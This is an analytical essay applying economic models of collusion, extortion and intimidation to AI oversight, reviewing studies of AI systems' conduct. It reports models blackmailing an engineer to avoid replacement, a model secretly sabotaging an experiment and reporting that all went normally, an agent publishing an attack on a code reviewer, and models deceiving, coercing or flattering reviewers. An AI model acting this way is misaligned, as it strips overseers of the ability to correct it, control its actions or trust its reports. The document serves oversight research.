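Polinsky and Shavell rely on honest outsiders to catch corrupt officers. Khalil and colleagues ask what a principal can do without such outsiders, using only pay. In their model, a firm's owner wants a worker to make an effort. Effort produces high output with probability *π*, while shirking always produces low output. High output proves the worker tried, so the owner sends a supervisor only after low output. With probability *p* the supervisor discovers whether the worker tried, and otherwise finds nothing conclusive. The supervisor can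 hide evidence alone, but can forge it only with the worker's help.

If the supervisor were honest, the owner would pay the worker a bonus of, say, 100 for proof of work and nothing for an inconclusive check. If the supervisor is corruptible, the owner has to satisfy two constraints to keep every report truthful.

The *coalition constraint* requires the owner to pay the worker and supervisor the same total whatever the report. Otherwise they will agree on whichever report pays the most and split the money. If the worker gets 100 for proof of work, the supervisor must get 100 for a report of "inconclusive" or "shirked".

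The *extortion constraint* requires the owner to pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting proof of work as for reporting "inconclusive". Otherwise the supervisor can credibly threaten to hide the proof.

It is hard to satisfy both constraints. The supervisor earns 100 for "inconclusive", so the extortion constraint requires at least 100 for proof of work as well. Proof of work then pays the pair 200 in total, so the coalition constraint requires 200 for "inconclusive". Every increase in one payment forces an increase in the other. The only solution is to pay the worker the same 100 for an inconclusive check as for proof of work and pay the supervisor nothing in either case, so that the supervisor has nothing to sell or to threaten the worker with.

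That solution is expensive because it also pays shirkers whom the supervisor fails to catch. Suppose effort succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who works then has low output, and gets the bonus, 40% of the time. If the supervisor discovers the truth only half the time, someone who shirks gets the bonus 50% of the time, so the bonus encourages shirking and the owner should ignore the supervisor. If the supervisor discovers the truth 80% of the time, shirkers get the bonus only 20% of the time, so it encourages work. In general, the bonus encourages work only if the supervisor's accuracy *p* exceeds *π*, the chance that effort succeeds.

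The owner can do better by letting the worker and supervisor collude when the check is inconclusive. The official bonus for an inconclusive check goes back to zero, and the supervisor still earns nothing for reporting one. The two then forge proof of work and share the 100. If the supervisor takes 60, the worker keeps 40.

| Supervisor finds | Honest reports throughout | Collusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
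| Proof of work | Worker 100, supervisor 0 | Worker 100, supervisor 0 |
| Nothing conclusive | Worker 100, supervisor 0 | Worker 40, supervisor 60, after forging proof |
| Proof of shirking | Worker 0, supervisor 100 | Worker 0, supervisor 100 |

The owner pays 100 either way, but the worker now does better with real proof than without it. The bribe acts as a penalty that the owner could not impose directly without making extortion possible. This restores some of the incentive to work at no extra cost to the owner.

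Extortion, by contrast, removes the worker's reward for earning proof of work. If a supervisor can profit by threatening to bury that proof, the worker faces the same threat with or without it: a report of "inconclusive". The two therefore reach the same bargain in both cases. The contract in which everyone reports honestly also treats these cases alike, but it costs less because the owner pays the supervisor nothing extra. So the owner should never choose a contract that leads to extortion.

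Khalil and colleagues would tolerate bribery only when it leads the supervisor to report an inconclusive check as a good one. A supervisor who finds proof of shirking is still paid enough to report it. The paper compares the tolerated collusion to the leniency of many job appraisals, which employers know about and put up with.

The result also depends on several conditions besides the supervisor's accuracy:

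- **Bargaining power.** The bribe has to hurt. If the worker can get a forged report for a token payment, allowing collusion gains the owner nothing, which is a warning for AI review wherever developers hold most of the bargaining power over their reviewers.
- **Limited liability.** The model assumes that the owner cannot pay anyone less than zero. If the owner could impose an unlimited penalty for proven shirking, even a small chance of discovery would be enough to make everyone work.
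- **Outside options.** A worker with a good alternative job will not accept a contract that might leave them with nothing after they have worked hard. The owner has to pay them well for inconclusive checks anyway, so the supervisor has little to threaten them with.

In one extension of the model, shirkers sometimes get lucky and produce high output, so the owner inspects after good results as well as bad ones. If a check after a good result is inconclusive, the worker probably didn't shirk. The owner can therefore pay the bonus, which leaves no reason for a bribe. Collusion is still worth allowing after a bad result.

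The claim that extortion is never worth allowing has exceptions in related models. Henke (2015), in *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium*, applies the model to tax collection and again finds that allowing bribery can be best. But Henke also assumes that some taxpayers cannot make side deals, and that the tax authority doesn't know which ones. Rich taxpayers who cannot make such deals may still receive the tax breaks that the authority gives to discourage cheating. If rich taxpayers have to pay off an auditor to get the breaks, the authority can withhold them from those who can't make side deals. Extortion then helps the authority separate the two groups, so the claim that it is never worth allowing depends on everyone being open to a deal.

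### Penalties for extortion

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish extortion, which sounds like the reverse of Khalil and colleagues' conclusion. They agree that extortion does harm, but they worry about what an officer will do instead if it is punished.

The inspector in the earlier example would earn 6,000 for a false charge and demands 8,000 from a clean factory not to file it. If a new penalty makes taking the factory's money too risky, the inspector can still profit by filing the false charge, and the factory then pays 10,000 instead of 8,000. If the penalty is too weak to prevent the deal, the inspector will want more money to cover the added risk. Either way, staying clean becomes more expensive, so the penalty reduces deterrence.

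Polinsky and Shavell would instead impose the largest possible penalty for framing. An inspector who would lose money by filing a false charge cannot credibly threaten to file one, so the penalty prevents both extortion and framing.

They acknowledge that their conclusion could fail in at least two situations. First, officers may have to work to create opportunities to frame people, in which case punishing extortion makes that work less worthwhile. Second, some officers may be bluffing. If innocent people cannot tell bluffers from officers who would frame them, they will pay both, and a penalty for extortion stops the bluffers without causing more framing. Bluffing could well be common in the review of AI systems, since a reviewer who fails a sound system out of spite risks their own reputation.

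Later work is more favourable to penalties. *Controlling Extortion and Collusion* (Banerjee, Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2025) models a bureaucracy in which officers' moral standards depend on how many of their colleagues are corrupt. In this model, extortion occurs only when penalties and the cost of complying with the rules are both low. Higher penalties, more accurate courts and active independent auditors, such as the press, all limit it.

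### Changing the fines

The remedies so far don't change the fine for the original offence. Mishra and Mookherjee argue that keeping this fine fixed makes the problem look harder than it is. A factory is deterred by the difference between what it pays for polluting more and what it pays for polluting less. If extortion adds the same amount to every factory's costs, that difference doesn't change.

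By the formula given earlier, an inspector can add the same amount to the factory's costs however much it pollutes. Suppose that amount is 100, and the right fines are 200 for light pollution, 600 for moderate pollution and 950 for heavy pollution. Extortion raises the first two costs to 300 and 700. It would raise the third to 1,050, but a factory that owns only 1,000 can't pay more than that. A heavy polluter already stands to lose everything it owns, so it would pay nothing more for polluting even more.

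The remedy is to reduce every fine by 100. Inspectors still extort, so factories pay 200, 600 and 950 in total, as the government intended. The government recovers the lost revenue by cutting inspectors' salaries by the amount they extort.

Collusion requires a different adjustment. In the model, an inspector on an ordinary salary who colludes reports no pollution and shares the saving with the factory. If the inspector gets no bonus for collecting fines and nobody exposes the deal, each extra 100 in fines costs the factory only 50. The government can restore the right incentive by making fines rise twice as steeply with pollution. It may then have to start the scale lower, perhaps even with a subsidy for the cleanest factories, so that factories can still pay the largest fine.

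Corruption continues under both remedies. Mishra and Mookherjee call extortion "rampant" under their solution, but they consider the problem solved because factories pollute no more than they would if inspectors were honest.

Their method works even if some inspectors are honest, or if an appeal costs some factories more than others. But to take back what inspectors extort, the government might have to set salaries below zero, so that inspectors pay for the job. If they can't afford that, or if the law sets a minimum salary, the government loses revenue. The authors suspect that this is the main reason corruption is hard to control in practice.

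### Why the conclusions differ

| | Khalil and colleagues | Polinsky and Shavell | Mishra and Mookherjee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a supervisor frame someone alone? | Only by hiding good evidence | Yes, by false accusation | Yes, by overstating an offence |
| Who else can discover the truth? | Nobody | Honest enforcers | An appeal body, or the press |
| What can the principal change? | Pay | Rewards, penalties and the effort put into detection | Fines and inspectors' pay |
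| Advice on collusion | Allow it when evidence is inconclusive | Allow it if the best reward is low | Make fines steeper |
| Advice on extortion | Never allow it | Punish framing instead | Lower all fines |

Khalil and colleagues' advice never to allow extortion is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's advice not to punish it. A threat is credible when the supervisor would gain by carrying it out. Punishing an extorted payment leaves that gain in place, but Polinsky and Shavell's low reward and Khalil and colleagues' extortion constraint both remove it.

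Polinsky and Shavell do disagree with Khalil and colleagues about high rewards, because they sometimes accept extortion in order to end bribery. Khalil and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how often innocent people are exposed to extortion. If officers can rarely frame anyone, extortion does little harm and the state should concentrate on bribery. In Khalil and colleagues' model, a contract that permits extortion affects every worker whose effort the supervisor can prove, so extortion does much more harm.

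Mishra and Mookherjee are more optimistic because the government in their model can adjust the fines. Polinsky and Shavell consider a single offence, for which the best fine is everything the offender owns, so the government cannot raise it. Mishra and Mookherjee consider factories that can pollute a little or a lot, so fines have to rise with the amount of pollution, and the government can change how steeply they rise.

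Someone designing oversight therefore needs to find out how easily a supervisor can make a well-behaved party look bad, whether an honest outsider can correct the record, and whether the principal controls the penalties as well as the supervisor's pay. A rule taken from one of these papers may be wrong for a system where the answers differ from the paper's assumptions.

### From factories to AI releases

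In all three papers, corruption matters mainly for its effects on behaviour and cost, and it matters little whether the principal learns the truth. In Mishra and Mookherjee's solution to collusion, every report says the factory is clean. In Khalil and colleagues' model, the owner knows that some proof of work is forged but doesn't mind, because the pay scheme has already made everyone work.

A board deciding whether to release an AI system is in a different position, because it will act on the report. If reviewers report an inconclusive result as safe, the board may release a dangerous system even if the developer did its best. The economic case for allowing some collusion therefore doesn't apply to release decisions, though it might apply to routine checks whose only purpose is to keep people careful.

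The conflict over rewards does carry over, because reviewers and human overseers work for pay and reputation. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each fault reported has a reason to exaggerate faults. Paying for inconclusive findings is also risky, and a company may do it unintentionally through a sensible policy of testing further when in doubt. If an inconclusive review leads to another round of paid testing, a reviewer with good evidence of safety could earn more by leaving it out. The developer might then do the reviewer a favour to have the evidence included, which is the extortion that Khalil and colleagues describe.

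Developers also respond to money, so fines can deter them. Fines are less certain to work when the supervised party is an AI system. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) proposes modelling an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, which would let principals pay it by results. The proposal partly treats the agent and its provider as one, which may be reasonable for pricing a service but doesn't help a developer control its own system.

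### Whether AI systems respond to fines and rewards

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200, compared with 2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one.

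When the instructions only stated the requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed it every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400, its compliance fell to 34%, and with a likely audit and a fine of 7,200, it returned to 100%. Another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 100% to 48% when the small fine appeared, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's drop is far too large to be chance.

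The deterrence formula predicts the return to full compliance under the large fine but not the fall under the small one, since even a small fine makes breaking the rule more expensive than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this fall to a study of day-care centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. For models that behave this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of penalties out of the instructions.

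In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how an AI system weighs its user's costs, but not whether a penalty aimed at the system itself would change its behaviour.

Other researchers have offered rewards directly to language models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight kinds of task, such as sums and number puzzles, and found that promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed overall scores on difficult academic tests. But these experiments measured ability, and a system that is already doing its best cannot improve because someone offers it money. Belotti and colleagues also never paid the models. The results are therefore only weak evidence about whether a reward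 could persuade a system to follow a rule it would otherwise break.

Punishment between AI agents has also had disappointing results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting players punish each other slightly reduced contributions in a game where each player decides how much to contribute to the group. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave out in the next.

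*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI agents already pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, so liability or the loss of assets will influence them whenever it affects those goals. But the law has to penalise the right entity. In the article's example, the twins Anna and Betty are both content as long as one of them succeeds. Punishing Anna for what Betty did achieves nothing, and Anna might even confess to protect her sister. Two copies of an AI system with the same goal could be in a similar position, where shutting down the copy that misbehaved would be no deterrent if the other could carry on with the plan.

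The deterrence calculation also applies to training, with scores in place of fines. Suppose a developer trains a system on its overseers' reports, giving it 1 for a good report and 0 for a bad one. If the reports are accurate, good behaviour scores 1 more than bad behaviour. If overseers approve a quarter of the bad behaviour they see, the average gap falls to 0.75, and if they also report a quarter of the good behaviour as bad, it falls to 0.5. The gap matters even if the system doesn't fear penalties or want rewards, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

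## When an AI system threatens its overseers

An AI system that threatens its overseer is practising intimidation, which differs from extortion in the standard model, where the inspector makes the threat. The remedies for extortion mostly change the consequences of a damaging report, so they do nothing about leverage the system finds elsewhere, perhaps in the overseer's private email. If the overseer gives in, the principal is also likely to be misinformed, because the system wants a particular report, or a decision that depends on it, rather than a payment.

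Economists have mostly studied intimidation in politics, where the target is an official and the threat may come from a drug cartel, a company or a lobby.

### Silver or lead

Colombian judges and officials who work against the drug trade have often received a message in their first week asking "Plata o plomo?" ("Silver or lead?"), a choice between taking a bribe and being shot. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use bribes and threats together.

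In the model, a group wants a favour from an official, who would suffer a cost *c* from granting it, such as guilt or the risk of discovery. The group offers a bribe *b* for accepting and threatens harm *p* for refusing. An official on a salary *w* ends up with *w* + *b* − *c* by accepting and *w* − *p* by refusing, and so accepts if

*b* ≥ *c* − *p*

Each unit of harm the group threatens reduces the bribe it has to pay by one unit, which is how the lobby in the earlier example cut its payment from 3 to 1.7.

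In the 2006 model, some officials can't accept a bribe, because they are incorruptible or being watched, and the group doesn't know which ones. It pays only the officials who accept and has to punish only those who refuse. When most officials accept, threats cost the group little because it seldom has to carry them out.

Suppose that *c* is 10, the salary is 50 and half of all officials can accept. Suppose also that a bribe or punishment of size *x* costs the group *x*² to deliver. A group that can only bribe has to offer 10, which costs it 100, so it won't pursue a favour worth less than 100. A group that can also threaten does best by offering a bribe of 5 and threatening a punishment of 5. Each attempt then costs it 25, whether it delivers the bribe or the punishment. Half its attempts succeed, so it breaks even on a favour worth 50.

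| What the group can use | Bribe | Threatened harm | Smallest favour worth pursuing | Value of the job to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Bribes and threats | 5 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Bribes, and threats at a quarter of the cost | 2 | 8 | 20 | 42 |

Threats make bribes smaller. Dal Bó and colleagues connect this to the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that lobbyists seem to spend very little compared with what they can gain. Threats also make corruption more common, because groups with less at stake can afford to approach officials.

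In the model, the last column of the table determines who takes the job. People apply for public office if it is worth at least as much to them as private work. Abler people can earn more privately, and the recruiter picks the ablest applicant, so a job worth 50 goes to somebody who could earn 50 elsewhere. Once groups use threats, the job is worth only 45, and the recruiter hires somebody less able. The official loses the 5 whether they accept or refuse the bribe, so the threats also deter people who would never take one.

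Higher salaries could make up for this, but Dal Bó and colleagues note that they might have to be very large if the threats are violent. Giving officials fewer favours to hand out also helps, because fewer groups will then bother to approach them. Legal immunity protects officials from groups that use the courts to harass them, although it protects corrupt officials too. In the model, immunity reduces corruption where the courts are weak.

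A credible threat can achieve a lot with little punishment. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues observe that a group may punish an official partly in the hope that a friendlier one will take over.

The model is about politics, but its condition for accepting also applies to an overseer. An AI system will often have nothing to offer as a bribe, so *b* is zero and the threatened harm has to be at least *c*. An overseer is easy to intimidate if they could approve a faulty system with little guilt or risk of discovery. They are harder to intimidate if they would probably lose their job over a false report, but the AI system might respond with a worse threat.

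### Better pay and more attacks

That response seems to occur in Italian local government. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) studied what happens when members of municipal cabinets earn more. They used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, in this case one where pay jumps. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so if the outcome also jumps at the cut-off, the pay is probably the cause.

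Pulejo and Querubín found that higher pay for politicians led to a sizeable and statistically significant increase in criminal attacks on cabinet members. Better-paid politicians were also more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, an important source of money for organised crime. Pulejo and Querubín argue that criminals attacked better-paid politicians because they were less willing to cooperate.

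The simplest version of the Colombian model doesn't predict this, because the official receives the salary whether they accept or refuse. But in an extension, corrupt officials lose their salary if the courts catch them, so better pay raises *c*. If *c* rises from 10 to 14 in the example above, a group does best by offering 7 and threatening 7. The smallest favour worth pursuing rises from 50 to 98, so fewer groups approach officials, but those that do make worse threats. The model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, though in Italy the number of attacks went up.

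In the Italian study, Pulejo and Querubín attribute the effect of higher pay to changes in how sitting politicians behaved, not to better people taking the job, so the study doesn't show that threats keep able people out of office. It does suggest that paying AI overseers well to help them resist favours may expose them to more threats unless they also have protection.

### Blackmail in staged tests

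Most of the evidence about threats made by AI systems comes from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test in which a model working for a fictional company faced replacement and learned that an engineer was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

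This is intimidation in a slightly wider sense than in the economic models, because the threat was aimed at the engineer's decision about the system's future and no report on the system's conduct was at stake. Another test gave AI models the chance to let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Cancelling the alert would be an attack on an overseer but not intimidation, because intimidation requires an overseer who is alive to give in.

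Anthropic has since traced the blackmail to a gap in the model's training. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model worked independently with software tools. The researchers think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

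Training the model on similar scenarios in which an AI system behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the training examples also included the system's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations look nothing like the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

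According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. That is a large drop from 96%, but the earliest of these results are weak evidence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misalignment without removing much of it. Both models also tended to recognize the scenarios as tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests on Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that the scenarios were artificial, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025).

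Researchers have since measured how much this awareness matters by suppressing the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that represents the idea of being in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate then rose from 0% to about 7%. Awareness of the test therefore explains part of the perfect score, though 7% is still far below the rates of 2025.

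The results for later Claude models are more convincing, because Anthropic didn't train these models on near-copies of the test and the models also behave better in unfamiliar situations. But the scenario is now famous, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

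Claude models have improved, but some recent models from other developers still resort to blackmail in most runs of the original scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no blackmail in a small replication. It ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario with four models, three times under each of two sets of instructions. In all 48 runs, the models either refused or ran out of space while explaining a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

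Teaching a model good principles doesn't always help, either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model to follow three versions of a constitution, all of which told it to avoid harm and be honest. On the same family of tests, two of the three resulting models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often.

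### Going round the overseer

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 14 recent models from six developers. They chose to report four, none of which is a threat against an overseer: secret sabotage, help with fraud, deliberate mislabelling of other models' behaviour, and coaching an employee to leak information.

The sabotage case suggests one possible reason. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research assistant on a fictional project and objected to an experiment. The project leader restricted the system's right to post and told it the decision was final. In its reasoning, Gemini noted that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would restart it. It secretly disabled the part it objected to and reported that everything had gone normally.

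Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and concealed it in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these results, because they adjusted the scenario until particular models failed.

An AI system that threatens its overseer reveals a conflict, and the overseer can then report the system or shut it down. Secret sabotage carries no such risk until someone discovers it. A system that can get its way unnoticed therefore has little reason to threaten anyone, so a fall in blackmail doesn't by itself show that overseers are in control.

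Threats also seem to be a relatively weak way to influence an AI overseer. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), instructing AI proposers to coerce AI reviewers raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. The reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The best-known case outside a test involves Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name (Willison, 2026).

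The post complained that Shambaugh had rejected the code because it came from an AI agent, not because anything was wrong with it. According to 404 Media, it also accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, describes the same events. The rejection and the post are therefore well documented, but it is less certain who decided to attack Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) says the agent "allegedly" published the post.

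The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), denied asking for the post or reading it before publication. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix faults in scientific software, and mostly sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". The agent's instructions told it not to back down if it was right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it, but they didn't tell it to attack anyone.

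Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75%. The proposal, the attack and a later apology came within one continuous stretch of 59 hours, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have done. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, because nobody can verify the operator's anonymous statement and the operator waited six days to make it. He gives a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent. 404 Media is also sceptical of claims about such agents, noting that people have posed as AI agents on a social network meant for them.

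Shambaugh thinks it makes little practical difference which of these possibilities is true, because personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". In the Colombian model, when threats become easier to make, they also become harsher and worth using for smaller favours. Volunteer maintainers have no salary to make up for the abuse, so a few more attacks like this could persuade good reviewers to stop reviewing code.

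Whether the operator ordered the attack matters for deciding who the intimidator is. If the operator did, a person used an AI system to intimidate a reviewer, and penalties aimed at people might deter similar attacks. Lynch and colleagues describe a similar case from one of their simulations, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

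Shambaugh's role resembles a supervisor's, since maintainers judge contributions on behalf of the library's users. The attack fits intimidation less well because it came after the decision and without warning. Lynch and colleagues, like Shambaugh, interpret it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. If it was only revenge, it punished Shambaugh without threatening anything first, though it could still frighten the next reviewer who wants to reject an agent's work.

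### Leverage, credibility and a promise to stop

To intimidate an overseer, a system needs leverage, meaning some harm it could do. The overseer also has to believe that the system will do this harm if they refuse and won't if they give in.

Dal Bó and colleagues assume that officials are certain of both. The model is easy to adjust for an overseer who isn't. Call the chance of harm after refusing *r*, and the chance of harm after giving in *q*. The threat is then worth only (*r* − *q*) × *p*, and the overseer gives in if

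*b* ≥ *c* − (*r* − *q*) × *p*

Suppose that *c* is 10 and the system has no bribe to offer. If the overseer is sure that the harm will follow if they refuse and won't if they comply, a threatened harm of 10 is enough. If they think it has a 50% chance of following if they refuse and a 25% chance if they comply, the threatened harm has to be 40. If the harm is certain whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to comply.

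The evidence is strongest for **leverage**. In the staged tests, the researchers supplied the secret, so the results show only that models would use leverage if they had it. In the maintainer case, the agent needed no secret, because it looked up information about Shambaugh and had a blog where it could publish its attack. An AI agent with access to a company's email could easily come across something more damaging.

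The credibility of these threats is less certain. The blackmail tests counted threats but could not show whether a real engineer would have believed them. A system can't punish anyone after it is shut down unless it has arranged the harm beforehand. It would also gain nothing from the punishment unless other copies benefited from a reputation for carrying out threats. But the attack on Shambaugh shows that an agent, or someone using one, will sometimes publish damaging material about a reviewer, which makes later threats of this kind easier to believe.

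There is very little evidence that an AI system can credibly promise to stop. An engineer who gives in to blackmail cannot check that the system has forgotten the affair or that no copy of it will bring it up again. In the maintainer case, the agent apologised but the original post stayed online. The lack of a credible promise weakens the threat, but human blackmailers have the same difficulty and sometimes succeed anyway.

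The staged tests don't measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. That rate depends on how often a system meets a situation where it might make a threat, multiplied by how often it then makes one. The tests estimate only the second number, and only for the scenarios they include. Anthropic called its lethal scenario "extremely contrived", and few deployed systems will learn of an affair just as an engineer prepares to replace them. If such a situation arose once in a million tasks, a system that made a threat in 7% of those situations would do so 70 times in a billion tasks.

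But artificial scenarios are also a reason to doubt the reassuring results. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a score of zero is no better a guide to how it will behave in deployment than a score of 96%. The maintainer case avoids this problem because nobody staged it to test whether an agent would attack a reviewer, but it is a single case with an anonymous operator. The evidence supports treating intimidation as possible but not assuming that it is common. Developers can reduce the opportunities for intimidation before better estimates exist by denying a system access to its overseers' private messages.

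## When an AI system wins its overseers over

Suppose a coding agent has written a change with a fault in it, and an engineer must decide whether to approve the change. The agent might praise the engineer's judgement, argue that the fault is harmless, hide the test that exposes it, or offer to finish another of the engineer's tasks in return for approval. None of these is a threat, since refusing approval leaves the engineer no worse off. Only the last is an offer, and accepting it would be collusion.

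In the other three cases, the engineer may approve a faulty change while honestly believing it is sound. But flattery can also work as a reward. People enjoy praise, so a system would be giving overseers a small reward for approval if it praised only those who approved its work, but not if it praised everybody. Whether an overseer was rewarded or fooled affects the remedy, since higher pay or a threatened fine might stop an overseer from trading a favorable report for a reward but won't help one who has been fooled.

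### Flattery

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model flatters users or agrees with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

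They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model left people about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more eager to use them again.

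Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a choice of problems drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI system before deciding. The system gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but even it didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

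The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with franker advice, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can still contain facts a person had overlooked, so it may be better than no advice but worse than frank advice.

Models also differ a good deal in how sycophantic they are. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which used models to rate each other's answers, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic of those it tested and GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most. Conflicts at work drew less sycophancy than personal ones, which is mildly encouraging for oversight. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found no increase in sycophancy over time.

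A common explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people choose the flattering ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds only partial support for this. On average, people slightly preferred validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

None of these studies asked people to assess the system that was flattering them, so applying the results to oversight is an extrapolation. A sycophantic system agrees with what the overseer already thinks, so it could confirm the suspicions of an overseer who distrusts it. The more likely danger is that sycophancy makes reports less informative, because they reflect the overseer's first impression. Sycophancy would favour the system mainly by making overseers trust it too much.

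### Persuasion

People may not learn to distrust a system that keeps misleading them unless they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they never learned the answers, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive. Of the models' persuasion strategies, flattery was the most strongly associated with success.

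Overseers often don't get that feedback. If they approve a faulty system, the fault may take months to appear, and people may never trace it back to the conversation that won the overseers over.

AI systems are also more persuasive than most professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one study, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation about it. Elite competitive debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

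The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

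Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That gives little protection to an overseer who has to decide this week, but it is a reason to take a second look before renewing an approval. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they tested survey participants on public policy, whereas an engineer can run the code instead of taking the agent's word for it. Still, their result suggests limiting how much a system may write in its own defence, which is an easy precaution.

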